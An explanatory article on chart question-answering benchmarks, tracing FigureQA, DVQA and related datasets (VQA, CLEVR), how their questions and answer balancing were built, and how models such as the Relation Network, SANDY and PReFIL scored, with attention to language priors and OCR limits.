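# Chart question-answering benchmarks from FigureQA to ChartQA and what they measure about visual reasoning

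## What a chart question asks of a model

In chart question answering, a system receives an image of a chart and a written question about it, such as "Which country exported the most steel?", and must answer with a word, a number, or yes or no. *Chart Question Answering*, a survey by Hoque, Kavehzadeh and Masry (2022), gives practical reasons for wanting such systems: reading a chart closely takes effort, particularly when the question calls for arithmetic, and blind people could ask about charts they cannot see.

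Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of charts and questions with known answers. The main line of development runs through FigureQA (2017), DVQA (2018), PlotQA (2019) and ChartQA (2022). The models tested are neural networks that have learned from examples. Current ones are mostly vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. Researchers usually report a benchmark result as a single percentage, and what that percentage measures depends on what a model has to do to answer correctly.

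### From table to marks

Most charts start as a table. Drawing software turns each number into a mark, such as a bar, line, point or pie slice, using rules called visual encodings. For example, value might set a bar's height and category its colour. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) lists position, length, angle, area, volume and colour among the properties that encodings use.

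A reader has to work backwards from the marks on a chart to the data. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, called this the visual decoding of information encoded on graphs, and split it into elementary tasks such as judging where a point sits along a scale. According to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), they found that people judge position along a common axis most accurately, followed by position along axes that do not line up, then length, angle and area, with colour last. This is why bar charts usually show numbers as height against a shared axis and use colour for the easier task of telling categories apart. The ranking comes from experiments on people, though, so the same judgments may not be easy for a neural network.

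### Reading one chart slowly

Suppose that two invented countries, Norland and Sudova, harvest the following amounts of wheat, in millions of tonnes.

| Year | Norland | Sudova |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 40 |
| 2020 | 30 | 25 |
| 2021 | 45 | 10 |

A grouped bar chart of this table has three pairs of bars along the horizontal axis, one pair for each year. Norland's bars are blue and Sudova's are orange, and a legend in the corner matches the names to the colours. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 50, with a labelled gridline at every 10. The bars have no numbers printed on them. One question about this chart is "How much more wheat did Norland harvest than Sudova in 2020?"

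The reader has to find the bars for Norland and Sudova, neither of which is labelled with its country's name. The horizontal axis shows that they are the middle pair, and the legend shows which bar belongs to which country. *DVQA* (Kafle, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes the same process for a chart of algorithms and datasets: find the colour and hatching that stand for the dataset, find the group of bars for the algorithm, measure the bar against the axis, and interpolate if its top falls between two labelled values.

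Interpolation is simple proportion. Suppose the gridlines for 20 and 30 lie 100 and 150 pixels above the base of the chart. Sudova's bar for 2020 ends at 125 pixels, so its value is 20 + 10 × (125 − 100)/(150 − 100) = 25. Norland's bar ends exactly on the gridline for 30. The reader subtracts 25 from 30 to get 5, which a person might give as "5", "5 million tonnes" or "five million".

Small reading errors can grow when a model subtracts one value from another. If it places the top of Sudova's bar five pixels too high, it reads 26 instead of 25, an error of 4%. The difference then comes out as 4 instead of 5, an error of 20%. Worse, a wrong reading can still produce a right answer. A model that confuses the two colours reads 25 for Norland and 30 for Sudova, but if it reports only the size of the gap, it answers 5 and gets full marks.

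Other questions about the same chart need fewer or more steps. "Did Norland harvest more than Sudova in 2021?" requires only comparing two heights, without using the numbers on the axis. If the designer prints each value on its bar, the model can read the values instead of estimating them. *VisDoT* (2026), a method for training models on charts, treats reading printed numbers as a separate task from judging position, length and pattern. "What was Norland's average harvest?" takes three estimates, a sum and a division. Hoque and colleagues call such questions compositional because they combine several logical or arithmetic operations.

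*LegendBench* (2026) isolated the step of matching marks to a legend by changing only how the series were distinguished, while keeping the data, the question's intent and the other visual settings fixed. On scatter plots, the models' parsing accuracy was about 0.9 when marker shape identified the series, about 0.8 when colour did, and about 0.85 when both did. This step was therefore still a source of error in 2026, separate from any arithmetic.

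### Why a small change matters more in a chart

Swapping the two colour patches in the legend without moving any bars changes only a few pixels, but Norland's harvests become 40, 25 and 10. Its best year moves from 2021 to 2019, its rising trend becomes a falling one, and in each year the country that was ahead is now behind. Nearly every question that names a country has a new answer. The exceptions are those whose answers don't depend on which country is which, such as the two countries' total for 2021, which is still 55.

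A photograph usually contains many overlapping clues to the same fact, whereas a bar chart often has exactly one for each. Kafle and colleagues give the example of a street scene with a fire hydrant. Changing the hydrant's colour affects questions about the hydrant, but a viewer can still infer the weather from the colour tones and brightness of the whole picture.

Words also have less stable visual meanings in charts than in photographs. "Red" means the same colour in every photograph, but "Norland" may label blue bars in one chart and a dotted line in the next. A model therefore cannot learn a fixed appearance for "Norland" and has to look up what it refers to in each chart.

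### The parts of a benchmark item

A benchmark contains thousands or millions of such items, each with data, a chart of the data, a question, a reference answer, and a rule for scoring the model's answer against the reference. In the example, these are the table, the bar chart, the question about 2020, the number 5, and a decision on whether to also accept "5 million tonnes" or "4.9". The model normally sees only the chart and the question.

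A program can pick numbers, draw them as a chart with a plotting library, fill in a template question such as "Is X greater than Y?", and compute the reference answer from those numbers. Published charts are harder to use because the numbers behind them are often unavailable and people may have to write the questions and answers by hand.

Any of these parts can leak the answer. If the program that picks the numbers tends to favour the first country named, or a question template nearly always has the answer "yes", a model can score well without reading a chart. Researchers working with photographs encountered this problem before anyone built a large chart benchmark.

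### Guessing from the wording

The task with photographs is called visual question answering. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) assembled 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and collected three questions about each from online workers. They asked the workers for questions that any human could easily answer from the picture but that would stump an imagined smart robot, and said that each question should require the picture to answer. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer earned full credit if at least three of the ten had given exactly that answer, and partial credit if one or two had.

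The researchers tested how much the questions depended on the photographs by comparing scores with and without them. People scored 40.81% when they saw only the question and 83.30% when they also saw the photograph. A neural network trained on the questions alone scored 50.39%, higher than people who saw only the question, presumably because it had learned which answers usually go with which wordings. Adding the photograph raised the same network's score to only 57.75%, so it could reach most of its accuracy without the image.

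A blind baseline is a model denied either the image or the question, and its score shows how much a model can get by guessing. The version without the question scored 28.13% here, slightly below the 29.66% from answering "yes" to everything. The version without the image matters most for charts. A score of 60% is respectable if an image-blind model gets 20%, but almost worthless as evidence of chart reading if that model gets 58%.

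In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) traced where the guesses came from. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the workers had written their questions while looking at the picture, and people seldom ask about objects that aren't there.

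To fix this, they gave each question a second photograph. Workers looked at 24 images similar to the original and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, so a model using only the words would get at least one of the pair wrong. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image. The best existing model, trained on the old data, fell from 60.36% to 54.22% on the balanced set, which is good evidence that it had been relying on the wording. After retraining on the full balanced data, it recovered to 59.14%, while the language-only model reached 43.01%, down from 48.21% on the old data but still high for a model given no image. The gap between the two models thus grew from about 12 points to about 16.

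### Synthetic scenes as a remedy

Photographs are hard to correct in this way because nobody can rearrange a street scene to balance the answers. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses computer-drawn scenes instead. The paper compares the models of the day to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. The benchmark has 100,000 scenes and about a million questions that a program generated. Each scene contains three to ten objects, which are cubes, spheres or cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours.

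The program records every object in each scene, with its properties and position. Each question is also a short procedure that a computer can run on that record. To answer "How many red things are there?", the computer takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them, so the reference answer is certain. Because the program can generate any number of questions, it can discard surplus ones until the answers to similarly worded questions are spread roughly evenly. A model that can't see the image then has little to learn from the wording.

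The program's attempt to make the answers uniform mostly worked. The image-blind network scored close to 12.5% on questions about an object's colour, which is chance with eight colours, and close to 50% on questions about size, which is chance with two sizes. On counting questions it scored 42%, because a scene of at most ten objects contains small groups far more often than large ones, and the program could not make those answers uniform. Two of the models that did see the image did no better on counting.

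This kind of control also makes failures easier to locate. On questions that asked whether two objects shared a property, every model in the study scored about 50%, with or without the image. The strongest model was good at naming a single object's property, so the difficulty lay in keeping track of two objects and comparing them, as a chart reader does with two bars. Johnson and colleagues cautioned that a hand-built system based on the rules of the CLEVR world might score well there and be useless elsewhere.

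### FigureSeer

FigureSeer (2016) was a dataset of real figures and a system for extracting results from research papers. *FigureQA* (Kahou, Michalski and colleagues, 2017) describes the dataset as containing 60,000 images of figures that crowdworkers labelled by type, and a smaller set of 600 with richer annotations of the axes, legends and plotted data. Only the smaller set is suitable for chart questions, because computing a reference answer requires the plotted values.

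The system worked through a figure in roughly the same order as the reader of the wheat chart, with a separate component for each stage. It located the plot area in 99.2% of test figures and found about 73% of the legend labels, but it traced every curve correctly in only 26.4% of figures. The full pipeline got 17.3% of figures right, even though it was given error-free text for the figures.

According to Microsoft's *FigureQA* page, earlier figure datasets suited tasks such as classifying plots and extracting values, but could not test visual reasoning because they had no questions and answers. This is slightly overstated, since FigureSeer's system did answer template questions, such as which method performed best on a given dataset. Kahou and colleagues make a narrower criticism: FigureSeer's questions mix reasoning about a figure with the separate tasks of locating axes, recognising characters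 and matching line styles to legend entries, so a model must do all of these well before its reasoning can make a difference. They acknowledge that FigureSeer has the advantage of real data, but they followed CLEVR in generating all the data for their own benchmark.

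## FigureQA: comparing colours and curves with yes/no questions

FigureQA (2017) consists of charts that a program drew from invented numbers and yes/no questions about how the marks in them compare. Microsoft's *FigureQA Dataset* page lists 100,000 charts and 1,327,368 questions for training. There are also two validation sets, which researchers use to tune a model, and two test sets. Each of these four sets has 20,000 charts and about 265,000 questions.

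### Building a chart and its questions

Kahou and colleagues' program draws five types of chart: vertical bar, horizontal bar, pie, line and dot-line. A bar chart has two to ten values, scattered at random or arranged along a straight line or a bell shape. A pie chart has two to seven slices. A line chart has two to seven lines of 5 to 20 points each, and each line is straight, straight with added noise, or quadratic. Dot-line charts use the same shapes but show the lines as discontinuous.

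Bokeh, an open-source plotting library, then draws the charts from the numbers on a white background. The program varies the font size, the proportions of the chart and the presence of gridlines, and places the legend inside or outside the plot area with equal probability. The researchers also modified Bokeh to record the position of every mark, label and legend entry. They published these positions and the underlying numbers with the images so that others could train on them or write new questions.

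FigureQA names every bar, line or slice after its colour. An aqua bar is labelled "Aqua", and a question might be "Is Midnight Blue greater than Aqua?" The name "Aqua" always means the same colour, whereas in the wheat chart only the legend connected Norland with blue. A network can therefore learn the colour from the training examples without reading a label. The questions use only 85 different words.

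Six of the 15 question templates apply to bar and pie charts. They cover whether a bar or slice is the minimum, maximum, low median or high median, and whether it is less than or greater than another. The low and high medians are the two middle-ranked bars when the number of bars is even, and the same bar when it is odd. The nine templates for lines cover the smallest and largest area under the curve, the lowest and highest value, the smoothest and roughest curve, whether one line is less than or greater than another, and whether two lines intersect.

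Templates like these can produce lopsided answers. Asking whether each bar in a five-bar chart is the maximum would give one "yes" and four "no"s, so a model that always answered "no" would score 80%. The program instead generates one "yes" question and one "no" question for each template that applies, then discards questions until the two answers are equally common for every template. A network that saw only the questions scored 50.01%, so this balancing worked.

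Another risk is that a model learns colours too narrowly, for instance by recognising crimson only on vertical bars. To test for this, FigureQA splits its 100 colours into two sets of 50. In the training charts, vertical bars, lines and pies use a set that includes crimson and royal blue, while horizontal bars and dot-lines use a set that includes sienna and light coral. One test set keeps this arrangement and the other swaps it. The swapped set includes crimson horizontal bars, a combination absent from training, although the training charts contain both crimson and horizontal bars.

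The idea of swapping colours between training and testing comes from CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-drawn scenes. Johnson and colleagues trained models on scenes in which cubes and cylinders had separate palettes, then swapped the palettes for testing. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, the strongest model's accuracy fell from 85% to 51%. Its accuracy on spheres, which came in all eight colours in both training and testing, stayed about the same.

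### Judging by eye

Kahou and colleagues wanted to encourage models with an "intuitive" understanding of charts. Most systems at the time tried to recover the data table and then work from the numbers. The researchers point to mathematics exams such as the GRE, where people often answer questions about a figure by looking at it, without listing the coordinates of its points. A viewer can usually see which of five bars is tallest before knowing the value of any of them.

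The templates suit this aim because none of them requires a value from an axis, but they can't stop a model from estimating values anyway. A model that estimates the percentages of two pie slices and subtracts them gets the same mark as one that compares the slices directly. The program also computes the reference answers from the exact numbers in the table, including differences too small for anyone to see.

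### What makes a curve rough

The eye and the program disagree most about smoothness. To find the roughest curve, the program takes the slope between each pair of neighbouring points and adds up how much the slope changes from one segment to the next, ignoring the direction of the change. For a curve with n points, summing over i from 1 to n − 2:

Roughness = Σᵢ | (yᵢ₊₂ − yᵢ₊₁)/(xᵢ₊₂ − xᵢ₊₁) − (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) |

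Here are the scores of four small curves, each with points at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Curve | Values | Slopes | Changes in slope | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| Single peak | 0, 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1, 4, −4, −1 | 3, 8, 3 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| Wavering line | 0, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 4 | 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

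The zigzag turns three times and the peak only once, but the peak is the rougher curve because its one turn is so sharp. The quadratic scores twice as high as the wavering line, although most people would call the quadratic smooth and the other line jittery. The quadratic's slope only increases, so the changes in slope add up to the difference between the last slope and the first, 7 − 1 = 6. A strongly curved quadratic can therefore outscore a noisy line. FigureQA's line charts include both shapes.

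The human annotators did worst on these questions, answering 78.02% correctly for "smoothest" and 79.52% for "roughest", compared with 97.18% for "maximum". Kahou and colleagues report that the annotators struggled to consider both the number of deviations in a curve and their size, especially when one line had more deviations and another had larger ones, as with the zigzag and the peak. In some charts, the difference was also too small to see.

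An annotator who calls the zigzag rougher may see both curves clearly but define roughness differently from the formula, so some errors are disagreements about the word's meaning. A network has an advantage because it can learn how the formula ranks curves from many thousands of labelled examples.

### The Relation Network

The researchers trained four neural networks on the questions. The text-only network reads the question word by word with an LSTM, a network for processing sequences. The CNN+LSTM adds a convolutional network, which scans the chart with small filters and summarises it as a list of numbers. A variant replaces the raw image with features from VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. None of these three has a built-in way to compare one part of a chart with another.

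Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) introduced the fourth model, the Relation Network, in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. They designed it for questions about how things relate, such as the comparisons of two objects on which every model in the original CLEVR study had done no better than chance.

Applied to FigureQA, a convolutional network first reduces an image of 256 × 256 pixels to a grid of 8 × 8 cells, with 64 numbers describing what lies in and around each cell. The model adds the cell's row and column to these numbers and treats the result as an "object", whether the cell covers the top of a bar, part of a line or empty background. It then takes every pair of objects, oᵢ and oⱼ, and passes them, together with an encoding q of the question, through a small network g. With 64 objects there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs. The model averages the outputs, and another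 small network, f, turns the average into a yes or no:

answer = f( (1/N²) Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) ), with N = 64

For "Is Midnight Blue greater than Aqua?", a useful g would respond strongly when one object contains the top of the midnight blue bar and the other the top of the aqua bar, and its output would indicate which is higher. This behaviour has to be learned in training. Because the same g handles all 4,096 pairs, the model has to learn how to compare two things only once, not separately for every pair of positions.

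The design worked very well on simple scenes. Santoro and colleagues reached 95.5% on CLEVR, where people scored 92.6%, and 97.1% on the questions that compared two objects. On a simpler set of flat coloured shapes, the Relation Network scored above 94% on questions that related one shape to others, while a convolutional network without the pairwise step scored 63%.

They suspected that its remaining errors came from objects that hid one another and from questions that depended on precise positions. Questions about charts often depend on precise positions. Neighbouring cells in the 8 × 8 grid are 32 pixels apart in the image, but two bars may differ in height by three pixels, so the network has to preserve that difference in the numbers describing the cells.

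### Scores by question and by colour

On the test with swapped colours, the text-only network scored 50.01%, the CNN+LSTM 56.00%, its VGG-16 variant 52.47% and the Relation Network 72.40%. The editorial team at Microsoft's Montreal lab answered 16,876 questions about 1,275 randomly selected charts from the same test set and scored 91.21%.

Random guessing gets 50% on yes/no questions, so lucky guesses inflate these accuracies. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1. By that estimate, the Relation Network could answer about 45% of the questions, the CNN+LSTM 12% and the people 82%.

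Kahou and colleagues break down the results on the questions that people answered by template:

| Template | Charts | Relation Network (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is X the minimum? | bar, pie | 76.78 | 97.06 |
| Is X the maximum? | bar, pie | 83.47 | 97.18 |
| Is X the low median? | bar, pie | 66.69 | 86.39 |
| Is X the high median? | bar, pie | 66.50 | 86.91 |
| Is X less than Y? | bar, pie | 80.49 | 96.15 |
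| Is X greater than Y? | bar, pie | 81.00 | 96.15 |
| Does X have the minimum area under the curve? | line, dot-line | 69.57 | 94.22 |
| Does X have the maximum area under the curve? | line, dot-line | 78.45 | 95.36 |
| Is X the smoothest? | line, dot-line | 58.57 | 78.02 |
| Is X the roughest? | line, dot-line | 56.28 | 79.52 |
| Does X have the lowest value? | line, dot-line | 69.65 | 90.33 |
| Does X have the highest value? | line, dot-line | 76.23 | 93.11 |
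| Is X less than Y? | line, dot-line | 67.75 | 90.12 |
| Is X greater than Y? | line, dot-line | 67.12 | 89.88 |
| Does X intersect Y? | line, dot-line | 68.75 | 89.62 |

The network was better at identifying the largest element than the smallest, by about seven percentage points for bars and pies and nine for areas under curves. For people, these gaps were at most about one point. A possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that a larger bar or slice covers more pixels, so more of the grid carries information about it.

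Human annotators made most of their pie-chart mistakes when slices were similar in size. On dot-line charts, marks sometimes hid one another. Medians were hard to identify when a chart had many bars in no particular order. Annotators could answer "unknown" as a last resort and did so for 0.34% of questions, generally because two colours looked too alike or because a mark or the legend covered what they needed to see.

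The Relation Network scored 76.52% with familiar colours, about four points more than with swapped colours. This penalty appears much smaller than the one on CLEVR, but it depends on how the researchers decided when to stop training. For both scores, they kept the version of the network that did best during training on validation charts with swapped colours, which favoured versions that could cope with the swap.

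When the researchers validated on charts with familiar colours instead, the network scored 67.74% on familiar colours and only 60.35% on swapped ones. A developer who cannot foresee what new charts will look like has to validate on familiar ones, so 60.35% is the fairer estimate of how well the network handled new combinations. Kahou and colleagues had also reported 61.54% for the Relation Network when they announced FigureQA. Because scores vary this much, a gap of a few points between two models on FigureQA may come from training choices as much as from their designs.

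### FigureNet and models without special training

*FigureNet* (Reddy, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018) divides the task between separate modules. One lists the colours of the bars or slices in order, for example from left to right, and another ranks the bars or slices by size. Five bars might get the ranks 1, 5, 4, 3 and 2, with 1 for the smallest. These ranks and the matching colours are enough to answer all six bar and pie templates, so a final network only has to combine them with the question. The modules recover the order of the values in the data table, but not the values themselves.

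Reddy and colleagues first trained FigureNet's modules on their separate tasks, using the published annotations. FigureNet then scored 84.29% on bar and pie charts, against 77.33% for the Relation Network, and trained in 28.5 hours rather than about 355. People scored 93.29% on these chart types, but the comparison is loose because they saw charts with swapped colours, whereas *Answering Questions about Data Visualizations using Efficient Bimodal Fusion* (Kafle, Shrestha and colleagues, 2019) lists FigureNet's scores under familiar colours. That paper's own network, PReFIL, exceeded the human score on the swapped colours. Reddy and colleagues left unseen combinations of colour and chart type to future work.

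All of these networks learned from FigureQA's own training questions. *Learning How To Ask* (Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, on 200 FigureQA samples without training it on the task. It scored 58.4%, compared with 82.0% on 200 samples from a benchmark of photographs. GPT-4V's FigureQA score was only a little better than chance, with a margin of error of about seven points either way because the sample was so small.

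Models have improved greatly since then, but researchers still test them on program-drawn plots. In *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could describe simple features such as the number of panels in a figure, but their accuracy fell as the figures and questions became more complex.

### What the yes/no questions leave out

FigureQA tests only whether a model can find a mark by its colour and compare its size, height or shape with those of other marks. It could not include a question like "How much more wheat did Norland harvest than Sudova in 2020?", which requires reading country names from a legend and calculating a number. The question also needs grouped bars, while each FigureQA bar chart shows a single series. Kafle and colleagues add that FigureQA has no stacked or hatched bars and no negative values, and that its fixed templates lack the variety of questions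 written by people. Methani and Ganguly (2019) make a similar complaint in *PlotQA* about the lack of varied labels and complex reasoning questions.

Using a single plotting library also limits how different the charts can look. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts*, trained convolutional networks to estimate the ratio between the lengths of two bars. The networks beat people when the test charts resembled the training charts, but could do worse than people when details of the design changed. Even changes unrelated to the two bars affected the networks, whereas people responded mainly to the bars' lengths. The researchers found that the parts of the image that most influenced the networks' estimates were rarely the two bars.

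FigureQA's harder test changes only which colours go with which chart type, so a high score does not show whether a model could handle a different background or bar width. Kahou and colleagues regarded the benchmark as a first step. They planned to test models trained on FigureQA with real scientific figures, and to extend the benchmark with more templates or with questions written by crowdworkers.

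## DVQA: reading labels that change from chart to chart

In FigureQA, each bar is named after its colour, so a model can find "Aqua" without reading its label. DVQA (2018) removes this shortcut by labelling bars with ordinary nouns and pairing the nouns with colours at random. A red bar may be "branch" in one chart and "closet" in the next, so a model must read the text in the image to identify it.

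### The charts and the questions

Kafle and colleagues wrote a program that drew 300,000 bar charts with Matplotlib, a plotting library, and generated 3,487,194 questions about them. They based the mix of styles loosely on bar charts from a Google image search. The bars are vertical in about 70% of the charts and horizontal in the rest. Some charts have grouped or stacked bars, some have the legend outside the plot, and a fifth have bars filled with a pattern such as stripes or dots. Even rare features, such as logarithmic axes, appear at least 1,000 times in the training charts.

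The values vary much less than the styles. Nearly all bars show a whole number from 1 to 10 on an ordinary axis, or a multiple of 10 on a percentage axis. A model can therefore read nearly any bar's height by choosing among ten values, without having to tell 25 from 26 as it would in the wheat chart.

The program's template questions are of three kinds:

| Kind | What it tests | Example | Questions |
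|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | the layout of the chart | How many bars are there? | 471,108 |
| Data retrieval | finding one label or value | How many units of the item branch were sold in the store sister? | 1,113,704 |
| Reasoning | combining several parts of the chart | Which item sold the most units in any store? | 1,613,974 |

These counts from the DVQA paper add up to 3.20 million, but the paper gives a total of 3.49 million, so they show the proportions only roughly.

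DVQA has 26 question templates, and their wording changes with the chart's title. "What is the value of L?" becomes "What is the accuracy of the algorithm A?" in a chart about algorithms and "What percentage of people prefer the object O?" in a chart about preferences. A model also has to answer questions about counts with words ("two") and questions about values with numerals ("2"), according to the dataset's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *DVQA Dataset* (2018) reproduces.

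As in FigureQA, "yes" and "no" are equally common for each template with those answers, and Kafle and colleagues balanced the other structure questions similarly. A network that saw only the questions scored 21.00%, compared with 11.77% from answering "yes" to everything. It did best on structure questions, where most answers are "yes" or "no", but it also answered 25.76% of the reasoning questions correctly. Some of those answers can probably be guessed from the question alone. For example, if values run from 1 to 10, the answer to "How many items sold more than 9 units?" is likely to be small, whatever the chart looks like.

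### Why a fixed list of answers fails

Networks that answered questions about photographs were usually classifiers, trained to pick one entry from a list of the answers in the training data. This works for photographs because the same answer, such as "tennis", can apply to thousands of them. For DVQA, the list had 1,076 entries, made up of the 1,000 nouns used as labels in the training charts and a few dozen general answers such as "yes", "two" and "7".

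To answer "Which item sold the most units?", such a network must pick the right noun from the list. In training, the answer "closet" appears with bars of different heights, colors and positions. These features don't help predict the word, so the only useful evidence is the printed label, which these networks had no part designed to read.

Kafle and colleagues tested this with the Stacked Attention Network (SAN), which was among the best models for answering questions about photographs. SAN uses the question to give some regions of the image more weight than others, then picks an answer from a list. On questions whose answer was a label, it scored 0.10%, the same as guessing at random among 1,000 nouns, even though every correct answer was in its list. In the published examples, SAN answered "closet" to questions about quite different charts.

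Labels in questions are also difficult, because "branch", like "Norland" in the wheat chart, has no fixed appearance to learn. SAN scored 26.32% on questions with such labels, compared with 22.97% for the network that was not given the chart.

The benchmark has two test sets of 50,000 charts each. Test-Familiar uses the same nouns as the training charts, while Test-Novel uses 500 nouns that appear nowhere in training, so a classifier with a fixed list of answers cannot produce any of its labels. SAN scored 0.00% on questions whose answers were labels, but its overall score was almost the same on the two sets, 36.04% with familiar words and 36.14% with new ones. Because SAN could not read the familiar labels either, this similarity does not show that it copes well with new words. Comparing the two sets measures that ability only for models that can read some labels.

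### SANDY's local dictionary

Kafle and colleagues built two networks on top of SAN to handle labels. One of them, SANDY, gives each chart its own small dictionary, using optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the words and their positions from the chart image.

SANDY numbers the pieces of text in a chart by position. The text box in the lower-left corner gets index 0, the box nearest to it gets 1, the nearest remaining box to that one gets 2, and so on, up to a maximum of 30 boxes. SANDY then replaces any word in the question that matches a box with that box's index. Its answer list contains the general answers and 30 slots for indices, but no nouns. If the network picks an index, SANDY outputs the text from the corresponding box.

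An invented chart has four vertical bars, labelled "lamp", "river", "stone" and "bread" from left to right, with heights of 4, 7, 2 and 9. For simplicity, its only other text is the title at the top. The second column of the table gives the indices when the software finds every box, and the third gives them when it misses "river".

| Text | Index, all found | Index, "river" missed |
|---|---|---|
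| lamp | 0 | 0 |
| river | 1 | none |
| stone | 2 | 1 |
| bread | 3 | 2 |
| title | 4 | 3 |

With all the text in place, "How many units of the item stone were sold?" reaches the network as a question about item 2. The network can learn from many training charts that item 2 in this layout is the third bar, and it answers "2". For "Which item sold the most units?", it has to find the tallest bar, which is the fourth, and output index 3, which the program turns into "bread". The network never has to spell "bread" or have seen the word before, so new words should be no harder than familiar ones.

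If the software misses "river", the question about stone becomes a question about item 1. A network that has learned to connect item 1 with the second bar answers "7", the height of the river bar. Asked for the tallest bar, it still outputs index 3, which now refers to the title. Kafle and colleagues write that an error in a single word makes the encoding useless for the whole image. This slightly overstates the problem, since boxes numbered before the missed word, such as "lamp" here, keep their indices, but every later box gets the wrong one.

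A misspelling does less damage to the numbering, but it still breaks the match between the question and the label, as does a synonym. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about the "US" when the chart says "United States". DVQA's program copies labels into its questions exactly, so its test doesn't reveal the problem with synonyms.

### MOM spells the answer

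The other network, MOM (Multi-Output Model), has two branches. The first, SAN, handles general answers. The second predicts a rectangle around the label that answers the question, cuts out that part of the image, and spells the word one character at a time. A small classifier chooses between the branches based on the wording of the question, and it chose correctly on every test question.

MOM needs no separate OCR software, but it can fail at either locating a label or spelling it. Only 46% of its predicted rectangles overlapped the true one by at least half of the area the two covered together, and a rectangle that cuts off a letter usually spoils the word. MOM also made spelling errors, such as "lisit" for "list". On questions with labels as answers, it scored 12.78% with familiar words but only 2.93% with new ones. Accepting answers with one wrong character raised the second score to 12.47%.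 Questions that contained labels were as hard for MOM as for SAN, because both processed the question in the same way.

Kafle and colleagues tested SANDY with Tesseract, a free OCR program, and also with oracle OCR, a test condition in which the model receives the chart's text without errors. These are the results on Test-Novel, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Structure | Data retrieval | Reasoning | All |
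|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.90 | 9.80 | 25.76 | 21.00 |
| SAN | 94.82 | 18.92 | 37.25 | 36.14 |
| MOM | 94.82 | 21.40 | 37.68 | 37.26 |
| SANDY, real OCR | 96.42 | 37.78 | 41.49 | 45.81 |
| SANDY, oracle OCR | 96.42 | 65.55 | 44.09 | 56.62 |

SANDY's scores on Test-Familiar were within 0.2 points of these, so the dictionary handled new words as intended. Every network given both the chart and the question did well on structure questions, and these networks scored about 59% on structure questions about real bar charts from the web.

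Error-free text from oracle OCR raised SANDY's score on reasoning questions by less than three points, to 44.09%. Even with that text, SANDY scored only 27.77% on questions that contained labels, hardly better than SAN. It could turn "stone" into the right index, but then often failed to measure the bar. Its wrong values were often close, with small answers for short bars and large ones for tall bars. Kafle and colleagues suggest that the SAN design SANDY inherited may not be capable of precise measurement.

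### PReFIL

In 2019 the researchers behind DVQA, now joined by Robik Shrestha, replaced SAN with a new network and kept SANDY's dictionary. Kafle and colleagues called it PReFIL, for "parallel recurrent fusion of image and language". It processes a question in four steps:

1. A convolutional network with 40 layers scans the chart. PReFIL takes its output after layer 14, which captures simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and again after layer 40, which captures more complex combinations.
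2. At every position in both sets of features, PReFIL attaches an encoding of the question.
3. Small filters that look at one position at a time mix the two, so that each position ends up with a description that depends on the question.
4. A recurrent network goes through the positions one after another, in both directions, and condenses them into a single list of numbers from which a classifier picks the answer.

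PReFIL lacks the Relation Network's dedicated component for comparing pairs of positions and SAN's for weighting regions. It learned its image features from charts alone, whereas SAN and SANDY used features from a network trained to classify photographs.

The researchers removed one part of the network at a time and retrained it on 500,000 questions. The full version scored 91.32% on Test-Novel with oracle OCR. The score fell to 78.36% when they added the question only after the image had been reduced to a single summary, perhaps because a summary made without the question can lose the one bar that the question is about. Removing the complex features lowered the score by about five points, and removing the simple ones lowered it by about one. The recurrent network contributed very little, since replacing it with a plain sum lowered the score by only 0.18 points.

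### What better text reading changed

Kafle and colleagues tested four versions of PReFIL that differed in how they got the chart's text. The first had no OCR, only a fixed list of answers. The second used Tesseract on the whole image, as SANDY had. The third, an improved version, ran a separate text-detection program on copies of the chart rotated by 0, 45 and 90 degrees, then enlarged each piece of text and passed it to Tesseract. The rotation matters because DVQA's program turns labels sideways when they would otherwise overlap. The fourth had oracle OCR.

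The researchers also had crowdworkers answer 5,000 questions about 5,000 Test-Novel charts. They corrected small slips in the workers' answers, such as "five" for "5" or a single wrong letter. All the figures are percentages on Test-Novel:

| | Structure | Data retrieval | Reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReFIL, no OCR | 99.77 | 23.43 | 49.21 | 47.86 |
| PReFIL, Tesseract | 99.73 | 48.91 | 74.07 | 69.53 |
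| PReFIL, improved OCR | 99.57 | 67.13 | 80.73 | 80.04 |
| PReFIL, oracle OCR | 99.78 | 96.07 | 95.99 | 96.53 |
| People | 96.19 | 88.70 | 85.83 | 88.18 |

All four versions use the same network design, so the rise of nearly 49 points comes from the text. About ten of those points came from finding the labels more reliably before passing them to the same Tesseract software. Structure questions, which need no label, stayed above 99% throughout. Kafle and colleagues conclude that PReFIL's reasoning worked well and that OCR was its main limitation.

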